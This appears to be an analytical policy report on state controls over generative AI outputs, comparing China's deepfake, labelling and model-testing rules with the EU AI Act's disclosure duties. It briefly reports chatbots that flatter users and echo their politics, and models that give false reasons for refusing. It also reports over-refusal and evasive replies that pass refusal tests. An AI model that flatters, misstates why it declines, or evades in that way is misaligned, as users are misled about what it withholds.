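# Misinformation as a reason for state control of AI outputs

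## How governments argue from deepfakes to control of AI outputs

A generative model is an AI system that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a request. Such models can imitate a living person's face or voice closely enough that people mistake the imitation for the real person, and many governments give this as a reason to regulate what the models produce. Some require a notice on AI-made content, while others order websites to take certain content down or forbid companies to let a model produce it.

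These rules belong to a wider body of law on false information online, which is older than generative AI and has grown quickly. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) counted 409 such laws, drafts and policy documents worldwide between 1995 and 2025. Governments adopted or proposed 11 of them in 2016 and 71 in 2025. Only 17 of those from 2023 to 2025 (about 9%) mention deepfakes or other AI-made content, and almost none from before 2020 do.

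Many of the early cases came from elections, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several from 2024. That February, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that the existing law on automated phone calls covers AI-cloned voices, and it later fined a consultant $6 million for commissioning such a call. In April, during India's election campaign, fake videos circulated that showed two film actors endorsing a party. In May, the Election Commission of India told parties to remove any deepfake within three hours of learning of it.

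### Deepfakes, synthetic media and misinformation

Synthetic media are text, images, audio or video made or substantially altered with AI. A deepfake is a synthetic image, recording or video that falsely appears to show a real person, place or event, but people use the word loosely. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026), a paper on watermarking, notes that scholars and reporters switch between "deepfakes" and "generative AI content".

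Legal definitions of deepfakes can also be wider than the everyday one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) extend the term to people and events that could plausibly exist, so an invented but lifelike presenter can count, while a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. Content can be a deepfake even if its maker did not mean to deceive anyone.

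Misinformation is false or misleading content, regardless of intent, and disinformation is the deliberate kind. Abbas and colleagues follow another common usage, in which "misinformation" means only falsehoods that people spread without malice. The broader sense suits a discussion of AI rules better, because a label or a filter works the same way whatever the content's creator intended.

Suppose three items about the same finance minister appear online on one day:

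- A comedy show posts an AI-made video of her juggling banknotes, with a notice that AI made it. This is synthetic, and EU law would treat it as a deepfake (with a lighter labelling duty, because it is evident satire), but it misleads nobody.
- An anonymous account posts genuine footage of her leaving a bank, under a caption saying that police have just arrested her. They have not. This is misinformation, and AI had no part in it.
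- A chatbot writes, correctly, that her budget speech starts at noon. This is synthetic and true.

A rule based on AI origin can cover the comedy video and the chatbot's sentence, but not the false caption. The caption would fall under a rule based on falsehood, but somebody would then have to decide what is false. About a quarter of the instruments that Abbas and colleagues counted give a designated body that power. Their preliminary review suggests that ministers or administrative agencies usually make the initial decision and courts hear appeals.

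### Where a state can act

The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes three layers in how a generative AI product is made. Companies first train a base model on a very large body of data. They then turn it into a tool that follows some instructions and declines others, and finally build that tool into a product such as a chatbot. A state can intervene in any of these layers. It can also regulate the mark on the finished output, the platform that spreads it or the person who posts it.

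Rules on training apply earliest. A 2025 Australian bill, for example, would make it a crime to train AI technology for producing child abuse material. Rules on model behaviour specify what the finished model must decline to do. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that China requires companies to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. A company can comply by changing the model itself or the service around it, for instance by adding a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it. The paper notes that a filter affects only the company's own service, while a restriction trained into the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) goes along with every copy, including copies used abroad.

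AI outputs can carry two kinds of mark. A visible label is a notice that people can see or hear. A machine-readable mark is a sign of AI origin that software can detect. It may be a watermark, which is a pattern in the content itself, such as a slight bias in a text's choice of words. Or it may be provenance metadata, which is signed information attached to the file that records how the file was made or edited. EU law assigns the machine-readable mark to the provider, the firm that develops an AI system and places it on the market, and the visible label to the deployer, the person or body that uses the system professionally.

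Platforms can look for these marks and show a notice or take the item down. Lawmakers increasingly regulate platforms, which were among the regulated parties in 38% of the instruments that Abbas and colleagues dated before 2016 and in 69% of those from 2023 to 2025. Individual creators remain a common target, though the share of instruments aimed at them fell from 89% to 65% over the same period. A law can require them to declare that a post is synthetic, or punish them for posting it.

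Liu and colleagues observe that outsiders can find and count deleted posts, but only the person who made a request sees the model decline it. Limits on a model also affect work that platform rules never covered, such as drafting a letter or translating a leaflet.

Developers limit model behaviour through alignment, the effort to make an AI system act in line with somebody's wishes, interests or values. A base model reproduces patterns from its training data. Developers then train it further towards answers that people prefer, and add policies on what it should decline, such as requests for instructions on building weapons. The alignment target is the person or body whose wishes, interests or values this training serves. There may be several, including the user, the company and the wider public. A user's wishes and interests can also differ. The Council of Europe warns that tools tuned for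 users' approval tend to flatter them and echo their politics, which researchers call sycophancy. A government that dictates what a model must decline becomes part of the target, far more than one that only requires a label, which can leave the substance of the answer unchanged.

### How far a control can reach

An output control is any legal duty that changes what a model may produce, or that requires someone to mark, keep or remove its output. These duties differ greatly in how much control they give the state over content.

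Disclosure rules, such as the EU's labelling rules, give the state the least control over AI outputs. They require that viewers be told when AI made an item, but they let the item stay up. The European Commission says explicitly that an unlawful deepfake remains unlawful even if it is labelled.

Some labeling rules also make content traceable to its source. Under the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), a file's metadata must include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the service must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission's position is that marks concern how the content was made, and providers should not process information about its creator for that purpose. Two laws that require labels can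 therefore have quite different effects on the person who requested the content.

Removal means taking down a particular item after publication. About 41% of the instruments surveyed by Abbas and colleagues provide for it. The known danger is over-removal. If a company faces a heavy penalty for leaving unlawful content up and none for deleting lawful content by mistake, its safest course is to delete whatever looks doubtful.

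A ban on a kind of output applies before any particular item exists. Singapore, for instance, passed a law in 2024 against online election advertising with realistic but false depictions of candidates. If a ban applies to the model rather than to advertising, the developer has to build it in. The model will then either decline openly (refusal) or avoid the request without saying so, for example by changing the subject (deflection). The incentive behind over-removal applies here too. Liu and colleagues argue that a developer who risks punishment for letting prohibited content through may prefer a broad boundary to a precise one.

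In the most extreme form of control, the state prescribes a viewpoint that the model must express. About a quarter of the instruments allow orders to publish a correction, which are a step in this direction because they make the publisher carry a statement it would not otherwise have made. A prescribed viewpoint goes further because it governs every answer on a topic instead of correcting a single claim, and it prevents deception only if the official view is true.

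This ordering is based on how much control the state has over content, not on how much a measure harms any one person. A dissident, for example, may well prefer a deleted post to a traceable one. Governments also haven't adopted these measures in order. Labelling and provenance rules make up only about 4% of the binding laws in the survey, and nearly all of them date from after 2023. Laws that fine or imprison people for creating or knowingly spreading prohibited content make up roughly 45%.

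### What users stand to gain and lose

In these debates, "the user" can mean the person who asks a model for something or the person who later sees the result. Governments most readily cite the interest in not being deceived, which belongs mainly to the viewer. The Commission's stated aims for the EU rules include reducing impersonation, fraud and manipulation at scale, and helping people make informed decisions.

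Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, argues that the international standard on free expression protects people's right to seek and receive information of any kind, including AI outputs, and their separate right to share an output as part of their own speech. The Council of Europe is more cautious. It says the protection due to AI-assisted expression is still under debate, and suggests considering how much of the expression came from a person's own agency and how far the output departs from what that person intended.

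A label on AI output can protect viewers, but if it identifies who requested the output, it puts that person's privacy and anonymity at risk. OpenGlobalRights' *Regulation of generative AI must protect freedom of expression* warns that requiring traceable provenance could interfere with the right to speak anonymously.

Users also want AI tools that work. Generative AI can turn speech into text and images into speech for people with disabilities, and it helps others explain complicated matters in plain language. An overcautious filter blocks some of these uses for people who weren't trying to deceive anyone.

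Finally, users have an interest in knowing when something is being withheld. The Oversight Board, which rules on Meta's content decisions, tested ten models for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The paper calls on AI companies to tell users when a law or government pressure has blocked or shaped an answer, and to name the country and the restriction. Users can't rely on the model's own explanation, because the Board found models that cited general policies against criticising named leaders and then wrote the same criticism of leaders of other countries.

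### The argument in four premises

Officials seldom lay out the reasoning in full, but to get from deepfakes to an output control they need four claims:

1. Synthetic misinformation does serious harm.
2. The proposed control reduces that harm.
3. The control stays confined to deception, and does not spread to criticism, satire or unwelcome truths.
4. The reduction in harm is worth more than what the control costs users.

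The claim that deepfakes cause harm can mean that people may believe a fake or that they may stop believing what is genuine. The second harm creates the liar's dividend, the benefit a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. A control could reduce one harm and do little about the other. For example, taking down a forged recording does not stop a politician from calling an authentic one forged.

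The claim about harm is also the only one of the four that can be settled without considering a particular control; the others must be argued again for each control. Proof that deepfakes ruin lives would not show that labels help, and proof that labels help would not justify a ban. Stronger controls often make one part of the argument easier and another harder. Making a video impossible to find stops it from deceiving people, but the power to do this is harder to confine to deception, and its misuse by officials does users more harm. The European Convention on Human Rights similarly requires a restriction on expression to have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be necessary in a democratic society.

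Governments differ over which of these claims they accept and which controls they think the claims justify. The EU accepts the argument for disclosure but leaves other laws to determine which content is legal. India and other states that require both labels and fast removal put more weight on stopping fakes before they spread. China's government has less need to show that its controls apply only to deception, because its rules also openly protect state power and social stability.

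Free-expression critics mostly dispute the claims that controls can be confined to deepfakes and would do little harm to lawful speech. The Future of Free Speech, a research group, warns that even well-intentioned AI rules may shrink the space for lawful expression. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, describes a "User Empowerment" approach that locates harm in how people use a tool, never in the tool itself. Someone who takes that view can agree that deepfakes do serious harm and still oppose controls on the model, because they think the law should punish people who use deepfakes to commit fraud.

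## China: the state as guardian of public information

China's government issued its first rules on deepfakes in 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared. The rules covered online audio and video and came from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and two other agencies. An unnamed official explained the reasons for them in an interview, the CAC's *国家互联网信息办公室有关负责人就《网络音视频信息服务管理规定》答记者问* (2019). By then, 759 million people in China watched video online. The official warned that "deep forgery" could help people endanger national security, damage social stability, disturb public order or violate the rights of others. Most of China's later rules on AI also address both political security and the rights of private citizens.

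### The government's case

Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC bureau that turns policy into technical rules, published a long defence of the current system in February 2026, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. Yu notes that synthetic speech, images and video have become very realistic and that people use them for disinformation and fraud. This harms the victims directly and gradually erodes everyone else's trust in what they see online, which Yu regards as a threat to social stability and national security. Yu therefore argues that the public needs a simple way to recognise AI-made content, and that the authorities need to be able to tell whether AI generated an item, who generated it and where.

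On this view, reliable public information is a shared resource, like clean water, that the state must maintain. Anyone who contributes information should be answerable for it, and so should the companies that make the tools and carry the posts. Yu borrows Xi Jinping's phrase for the goal, a "clean and upright cyberspace". Yu gives no figures for how much fraud or disinformation AI has caused in China, and treats the harm as obvious.

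Fraud has been part of the official case from early on. Jiang reported in *China's internet censors target technology behind deepfakes* (*South China Morning Post*) that when the government announced its rules on synthetic media in 2022, the regulator said it feared unchecked development would lead to crimes such as online scams.

The stated purposes differ somewhat from one rule to the next. The 2022 rules open with a commitment to carry forward the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve values, including prosperity, harmony, patriotism and honesty. They then cite national security and citizens' rights. The purpose clause of the 2025 labelling rules lists only the healthy development of AI, consistent labelling, citizens' rights and the public interest. It does not mention the Core Socialist Values or national security, but the 2025 rules name the earlier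 rules as part of their legal basis.

### The Deep Synthesis Provisions

"Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or edits text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, so it covers chatbots as well as face-swapping apps. The central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) took effect on 10 January 2023.

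*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (Oxford China Policy Lab, 2026) describes two forerunners of the Provisions. The 2019 rules required prominent labels on synthetic audio and video and banned the use of such technology for fake news. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022, required platforms to add any missing label before passing content on. The Provisions extended labelling to text and virtual scenes and added duties concerning users and their requests as well as the output.

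Article 6 of the Provisions bars anyone from using deep synthesis for activities that other laws prohibit, including harming "the image of the nation", or to make or spread "fake news information". The Provisions define six groups of technology in some detail but don't define fake news.

Under Article 9, a provider must verify each user's real identity, for instance through a mobile number or an identity card, and must deny publishing services to anyone it hasn't verified. Article 10 requires it to review both users' inputs and the model's outputs. The provider must maintain a library of features that identify "illegal and negative" content, keep logs and report what it finds to the authorities. It must also act against the users concerned, with measures ranging from a warning to closing the account. A request alone can trigger these duties, even if the model produces nothing. If false information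 spreads, Article 11 requires the provider to refute it and inform the regulator.

Article 14 is the clause most plainly written for victims of deepfakes. A provider whose tool edits faces or voices must prompt its users to notify the person concerned and obtain that person's separate consent, but the article doesn't require the provider to check that the person agreed.

Articles 16 and 17 establish two kinds of label. Every output must carry a technical mark that doesn't interfere with use. A conspicuous notice is required only where the service might confuse or mislead the public, as with imitated voices, swapped faces or a chatbot that writes like a person. Article 18 forbids anyone from removing or hiding either label.

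Finally, services with "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization" must register with the authorities (Article 19) and carry out a security assessment before launching new functions (Article 20). These criteria don't depend on whether a service is deceptive, so a chatbot that gave only accurate answers could meet them if enough people listened to it.

### The Interim Measures on generative AI

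The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a second set of rules written with chatbots in mind, took effect seven months later, on 15 August 2023. They apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt companies and universities that only use the technology internally.

Article 4, the core of the Measures, requires providers and users to uphold the Core Socialist Values and lists what they must not generate: incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the nation's image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and, last, "fake and harmful information". The ban on falsehood is one item in a list that mostly concerns other kinds of content. Other parts of the article deal with discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and the accuracy of answers. The legal scholars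 Zou and Zhang describe the Measures as aimed at a range of risks, particularly those of information content.

Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the *producer* of online content. A chatbot company therefore cannot argue, as a social network sometimes can, that a user wrote the offending text. When the company discovers illegal content, it must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model through further training, and report the matter (Article 14). Retraining goes well beyond deletion because it changes what every later user can get.

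Article 17 again requires services that can influence public opinion to carry out an assessment and register. Foreign services that break the rules face "technical measures" under Article 20, which in practice means blocking. Providers also may not collect unnecessary personal data or illegally keep records that identify a user, and users may complain to the authorities about a service that breaks the rules.

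### Labels from the model to the post

China had required labels on AI outputs for years without specifying most of the technical details. The central government's Labelling Measures and a companion standard, GB 45438-2025, supplied those details when they took effect on 1 September 2025. OCPL calls the standard the first mandatory national standard on AI. It sets requirements such as the size of visible labels and how to embed metadata in different file formats.

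Suppose someone uses an AI app to make a video of a flooded street and posts it on a video platform. Each party has a job:

1. The app store must have asked the developer, before listing the app, whether it generates content with AI, and must have checked its labelling materials.
2. The app puts a visible notice on the opening frame or around the player, and writes its own name or code and a content number into the file's metadata.
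3. The user declares on posting that the video is synthetic.
4. The platform reads the metadata. If they identify the video as AI-made, it tells viewers so. If the metadata are missing but the user has declared the video, the notice says that it may be synthetic. If there is neither, but the platform spots a visible label or other traces of AI, the notice says that it is suspected of being synthetic.
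5. The platform adds its own name or code and a content number to the metadata.

It is unclear how hard platforms must look for such traces. OCPL describes an active duty to detect unmarked AI content. Yu, in the article that Geopolitechs translated, writes that detection is not mandatory because many platforms lack the technical capacity. The text of the Measures seems to support a middle reading, in which platforms must check the metadata but must warn about suspected AI content only once they notice signs of it. Cost also shaped other choices. The metadata need only record the last platform that carried a file, and watermarks are encouraged but not required. For short audio clips, the drafters devised a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code.

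The Measures also forbid people to fabricate labels maliciously. This could matter for genuine footage, which a false AI label can easily discredit.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require providers to log who receives copies without a visible label. Together with the earlier identity checks, these logs make it possible to trace a file to a person, though the labels that viewers see would not reveal this. The metadata identify the provider and the item, the provider's logs can connect the item to an account, and the account is tied to a verified phone number or identity card.

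Companies have complied in different ways. OCPL found that Dreamina, ByteDance's image and video service, labels output for free users but not for paying users. Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's video service for foreign markets, adds no visible watermark by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN. Unlabelled AI videos were still easy to find on major platforms in June 2026, while artists and writers complained that platforms had wrongly flagged their work as AI-made.

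Yu reports that in the first four months the main AI services labelled more than 150 billion outputs, and that platforms added notices to more than 220 million posts. In a survey one month after the start, 76.4% of internet users had noticed more labels and 60% thought they worked as a warning. The survey was run by the secretariat of the national committee for cybersecurity standards, the body responsible for the technical guidance, so it was evaluating its own work. The figures show labelling on a vast scale, but Yu gives no measurement to support the claim that the space for false information has shrunk.

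### How the law gets into the model

The technical standards turn "Uphold the Core Socialist Values", which is too abstract for an engineer to carry out, into lists, samples and percentages.

The first detailed version was TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). TC260 is the standards committee whose secretariat ran the survey, and companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei's cloud business helped to draft the document. Its successor is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, published as the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) and in force since 1 November 2025. Both use the same 31 risks, in five groups:

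- violations of the Core Socialist Values (8 risks, from subversion and separatism to pornography and "false and harmful information")
- discrimination (9)
- commercial violations, such as copyright infringement (5)
- violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or unauthorised use of someone's likeness (7)
- inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information (2)

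Screening starts with the training data. A developer samples each source, such as a website, before collecting from it, and may not collect if more than 5% of the material is "illegal and unhealthy". It samples again after collection, filters what remains, and tests the result. During training, safety must be one of the main criteria for judging answers. Annotators write or mark examples following rules about the listed risks, and the developer can use these examples to fine-tune the model.

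The developer then builds three banks of test questions. The first has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, and the developer checks how many of the model's answers are free of those risks. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the third has at least 500 that it should answer. The third must include questions on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a model that refuses every question about Chinese politics ought to fail.

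| | TC260, 2024 | Standardization Administration of China, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Most illegal content allowed in a data source | 5% | 5% |
| Manual check of training data | 4,000 items, at least 96% acceptable | the same, for each type of media |
| Software check of training data | 10% of the data, at least 98% acceptable | the same, for each type of media |
| Keyword list | at least 10,000 terms | at least 10,000 terms |
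| Acceptable answers | at least 90% in each of three checks of 1,000 questions | at least 90% in each of two checks of 1,000 questions |
| Refusals where the model should refuse | at least 95% of 300 questions | at least 95% of 300 questions |
| Refusals where the model should answer | at most 5% of 300 questions | at most 5% of 300 questions |
| Blocked information as training data | banned | no such clause |
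| When to suspend a user | after three violations in a row or five in a day | the provider sets and announces a limit |

The 90% test applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a company can't pass it by adding a filter and has to change the model itself.

A chatbot can fail the output assessment in the 2025 standard for being too cautious. Suppose human reviewers accept 926 of an imaginary chatbot's answers to 1,000 questions (92.6%) and the software check accepts 941 (94.1%), so it meets the 90% minimum both times. It also meets the target for questions it should refuse, refusing 291 of 300 (97%). But it refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer (7%), and the limit is 15 (5%). Missing a single target makes the whole output assessment "non-compliant".

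The developer loosens the model's restrictions and tests again. The model now wrongly refuses only 12 questions (4%), but it also refuses only 282 (94%) of the questions it should refuse, three short of the number required. It fails again because it must meet both requirements in the same test.

The minimum figures guarantee little about deception. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on false and harmful information, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25. A model that failed all of these and nothing else would still score about 97.5%. The refusal test has the same weakness. Only 20 of its 500 questions need to cover a given risk, and a model that answered all 20 and refused the rest would still refuse 96% of the sample. The same is true of subversion or any other single risk. Accuracy has no pass rate of its own. Developers must take measures to bring answers closer to "common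 scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", but gross errors count among the 31 risks only for certain sensitive services.

These figures are less binding than their precision suggests. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer of the May 2024 draft, Bit Wise points out that a "GB/T" standard is only a recommendation and that developers run the tests themselves. In the final version, the 90% minimum is in the main text, while the 95% and 5% figures appear in an appendix "for reference". The Georgetown University centre that translated the Standardization Administration of China's text also doubts whether the authorities can enforce the stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

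In practice a company can hardly ignore these requirements. It submits its annotation rules, keyword list and test questions with its application, and officials then test the model before the public may use it. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, says provincial offices often want more than the written minimum. Bit Wise reports that NetEase advises companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000 and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%. Training data are harder to police. An anonymous tech worker in Beijing suggested that companies could use non-compliant data and conceal it. Alibaba has argued openly for looser rules on data in exchange for tighter ones on output.

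### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Most enforcement comes in campaigns. The CAC runs a yearly series called Qinglang ("Clear and Bright"), which covers many kinds of online content. In 2025, it made the misuse of AI one of the targets.

MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) reports that the first phase of that campaign, from April to June 2025, targeted face-swapping and voice-cloning tools and poor labelling. Shanghai also targeted apps that undress people in photographs with one click, and TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports more than 820,000 removed posts there. The national total was about 960,000, so either Shanghai accounted for most of the removals or the two offices counted differently.

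TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) describes the penalties the regulator announced in February 2026 over unlabelled AI content, including invented stories and impersonations of public figures. A larger campaign began in April. HKCNA's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) gives the results of both phases, and *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, adds detail on the second.

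| Campaign or notice | Items removed | Accounts penalised | AI products, sites or apps acted against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | over 960,000 | nearly 3,700 | over 3,500 | MLex |
| February 2026, unlabelled content | over 543,000 | 13,421 | – | TechNode |
| 2026 campaign, first phase | over 6 million | over 26,000 | over 14,000 | HKCNA |
| 2026 campaign, second phase (to 2 September) | over 5.61 million | over 49,000 | over 2,400 | Xinhua |

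The sixfold rise in removed items between the first phases of 2025 and 2026 could reflect more AI content, more enforcement effort or a wider range of targets. The range of targets did widen. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) lists disinformation, the distortion of classic literature and "digital swill", meaning low-grade material with muddled logic, "harmful values" or distorted cultural narratives. 王's *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (2026), written for the state portal China.org.cn, reports that the first phase dealt with unregistered models, weak content filters, tampering with training data and faulty labels. Officials also took down nine open-source datasets. Xinhua's *查处账号4.9万余个 中央网信办深入整治AI应用乱象* (2026) lists typical cases from the second phase, including impersonation, harm to minors, altered classics and AI-run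 accounts that post fake comments. The published totals combine all these categories, so they don't show how many of the 5.61 million items deceived anyone.

The removals are also few compared with the volume of Chinese posts. OCPL puts video uploads alone at more than 130 million a day, so the 960,000 items removed in two months of 2025 equal less than 1% of one day's videos. The campaigns probably work mainly as a warning, which is also OCPL's interpretation.

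The police pursue individual users. In August 2026 the Ministry of Public Security published 14 cases of online rumours about businesses, several of which involved AI. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes two men who made fake videos of car crashes. Another man invented an accident involving a self-driving vehicle and claimed that a carmaker's video of a drifting manoeuvre was AI-generated, which the police said was false. That claim resembles the liar's dividend, and a label on synthetic content could not have prevented it. Most of the people in the 14 cases received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges.

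### Duties about deception and duties about politics

One way to sort these rules is to ask which duties would still block a true statement that is clearly labelled as AI-generated, such as an accurate summary of a protest that the authorities would rather not discuss.

The summary satisfies the labelling rules, the bans on fake news and on removing labels, and, if it contains no faces or voices, the clauses on those too. These rules all address deception about origin, identity or fact, and a government with no interest in political control could have written most of them.

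Other duties would still apply. Article 4 of the Chinese central government's Deep Synthesis Provisions requires services to keep to "the correct political direction", which the summary might not do. The summary might also count as harming the nation's image under the same Provisions, or as undermining social stability under the Interim Measures. Under those clauses, it is no defence that the summary is true or labelled. If the topic belongs on a developer's list of questions to refuse, the model should never write the summary. The rules give developers a reason to make their models refuse such requests, though how often Chinese models do so would have to be measured.

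Several duties serve both to protect the public from deception and to maintain political control, so the two aims are hard to separate. Identity checks help the police find both swindlers and critics. Prompt reviews can catch requests for forged bank notices or banned pamphlets. The testing standards list false information among the eight violations of the Core Socialist Values, so the same question bank, refusal test and fine-tuning cover both false information and political content. Where the standards set priorities, they put politics and discrimination first. As Bit Wise notes, only those two groups of risks require a keyword list and a refusal test, and neither group includes unauthorised use of a person's likeness.

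In the official view, this mixture is not a flaw, because public information is a resource that the state looks after, and a forged video and a call to overthrow the system both pollute it. But someone can accept the argument from fraud without accepting the rest, and the labelling rules don't technically depend on the rest. China could drop the political list and keep the labels, the consent clause and the penalties for impersonation.

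### Who gains

People whose faces or voices are copied benefit most clearly. Copying requires their consent, they have a right to complain to the provider, and the regulator has removed cloning and undressing tools from the market. But the provider does not have to check that they consented, which weakens the protection.

Fraud victims benefit less directly. A swindler using a cloned voice is unlikely to leave the label on, and OCPL notes that a screenshot strips the metadata from an image. Identity checks and logs probably help these victims more, because they give the police a way to find the sender afterwards. Merchants also gain from labels, according to Yu's article in Geopolitechs, which mentions customers who abuse refund procedures. Manufacturers gain when the police punish people for fake crash videos, though a company's interest in its reputation can conflict with customers' interest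 in hearing about real accidents.

Chatbot users get some protections that have little to do with misinformation. The Standardization Administration of China's standard requires companies to let users opt out of having their conversations used for training, within about four clicks. Its 5% limit on wrongful refusals also gives developers a reason not to block harmless questions. But the developer writes the list of harmless questions, and an evasive reply or an official slogan doesn't count as a refusal, so a company could meet the limit while telling users very little.

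## The European Union: tell people what is artificial

The European Union's main rule on synthetic media is Article 50 of the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force in August 2024. It requires companies and other organisations to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, and when AI has made or altered certain things they see, hear or read. Unlike the Chinese rules, Article 50 contains no list of forbidden subjects.

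### The case for disclosure

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, a web page that introduces a longer guidance document, notes that people find it increasingly hard to tell AI output from human work. Knowing what is artificial lets them make informed decisions and adjust how far they trust it. On this view, much of the harm in a deepfake comes from hiding that it is artificial. For example, a cloned voice can read an audiobook without deceiving listeners who know it is cloned, but a scammer could use the same voice to fool a bank over the telephone and empty someone's account.

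The best argument for disclosure is that it gives the state less power than a ban on false content. A ban makes officials judge what is false, even when the content is about their own government, whereas enforcing a disclosure rule mainly requires them to know how an item was made. Suppose an AI-written article accurately reports that a minister has hidden a loan. The minister's colleagues could use a law against fake news to call the article false and order its removal. With a disclosure rule, they could at most demand a notice that AI wrote it, and the public could still read about the loan.

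Disclosure also makes official mistakes less harmful. A wrong AI label can discredit a genuine photograph, but people can still see the picture while the photographer disputes the label, which they couldn't do if an official had wrongly had it deleted. A publisher knows how it made an item, so it can disclose the use of AI at once, whereas establishing whether a claim is true may take weeks.

Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) write in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that the labels are meant to tell people that content is artificial, not whether it is trustworthy. So someone who wants to know whether a labelled video is accurate has to find out in some other way. The argument also assumes that people notice labels and use them sensibly, which the law can't guarantee.

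### Article 50, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 50* page gives the current text, which has seven paragraphs. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of 20 July 2026 explain how it interprets the article, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the article's meaning.

Paragraph 1 covers chatbots, voice assistants and other systems that interact with people directly. Providers must design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission reads that exception narrowly. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot for the public does not, because someone can know that chatbots exist and still fail to recognise one. Mentioning it only in the terms of use is not enough. AI companions and services that give health or financial advice will probably have to repeat the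 notice. An AI agent that makes bookings or negotiates contracts must also disclose whom it is acting for. A system must identify itself as AI whenever somebody asks what it is, so the EU does require models to give one particular answer, which is true.

Paragraph 2 requires providers to put machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text, and to make the output detectable as artificial, so a mark without a working detector isn't enough. The methods must be as effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as is technically feasible, taking into account cost and the state of the art. In the Commission's view, the duty doesn't cover source code, single words or messages that only machines read.

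An exception covers AI that assists with "standard editing" or does not substantially alter what the user supplied. In its examples, the Commission treats correcting grammar, translating a text and colouring a black-and-white film as minor changes, but not summarising a text, replacing a face, or removing a person from a photograph in a way that changes its meaning.

Paragraph 3 requires organisations that use AI to read people's emotions or sort them by biometric traits to notify those people. It protects people from being analysed without their knowledge and has little to do with misinformation.

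Paragraph 4 requires deployers to disclose deepfakes and AI-generated or AI-altered text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. People must be able to perceive the disclosure without special tools. The Commission interprets the text category broadly, including storm warnings and articles comparing diets, but not fantasy novels or news summaries that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for them.

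Two exceptions limit these duties. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it, but can do so without spoiling the work. Text needs no label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The word "deployer" limits the labelling duty more than either exception does, because the AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. According to the Commission's guidelines, this includes someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. A month earlier, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) described a draft under which an individual might still have had to label a public deepfake on a matter of public interest. Anyone who regularly earns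 money from such posts counts as a professional, so a paid influencer must label a deepfake that an unpaid partisan may post unlabelled.

Officials may still have to judge truth under paragraph 4, because a deepfake must by definition falsely appear "authentic or truthful", and the Commission takes truthfulness to include factual correctness. They may also have to decide whether a work is evidently satirical or whether a subject is of public interest. If they get this wrong, a publisher may have to add an unnecessary label or pay a fine, but the content can stay up.

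Under Article 50, notices must be clear and appear no later than a person's first contact with the system or the content (paragraph 5). Other disclosure laws still apply (paragraph 6), and the Commission is to encourage codes of practice (paragraph 7). Each of the four duties has an exception for law enforcement, so the police may use an undercover AI agent or an unlabelled deepfake where a law permits it. Platforms that only carry other people's content have no duties under Article 50, though the Commission encourages them to preserve marks and labels. Chinese law requires platforms to check for such marks and labels.

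### Four cases

If an employee asks an AI tool to correct the grammar of an email to a client, the tool's provider need not mark the result, because the tool only assists with standard editing. The employee need not label it either, because a private message isn't a publication. If the employee instead asks the tool to rewrite the email in a way that changes its style and meaning, the provider must mark the text, but the client still sees no label.

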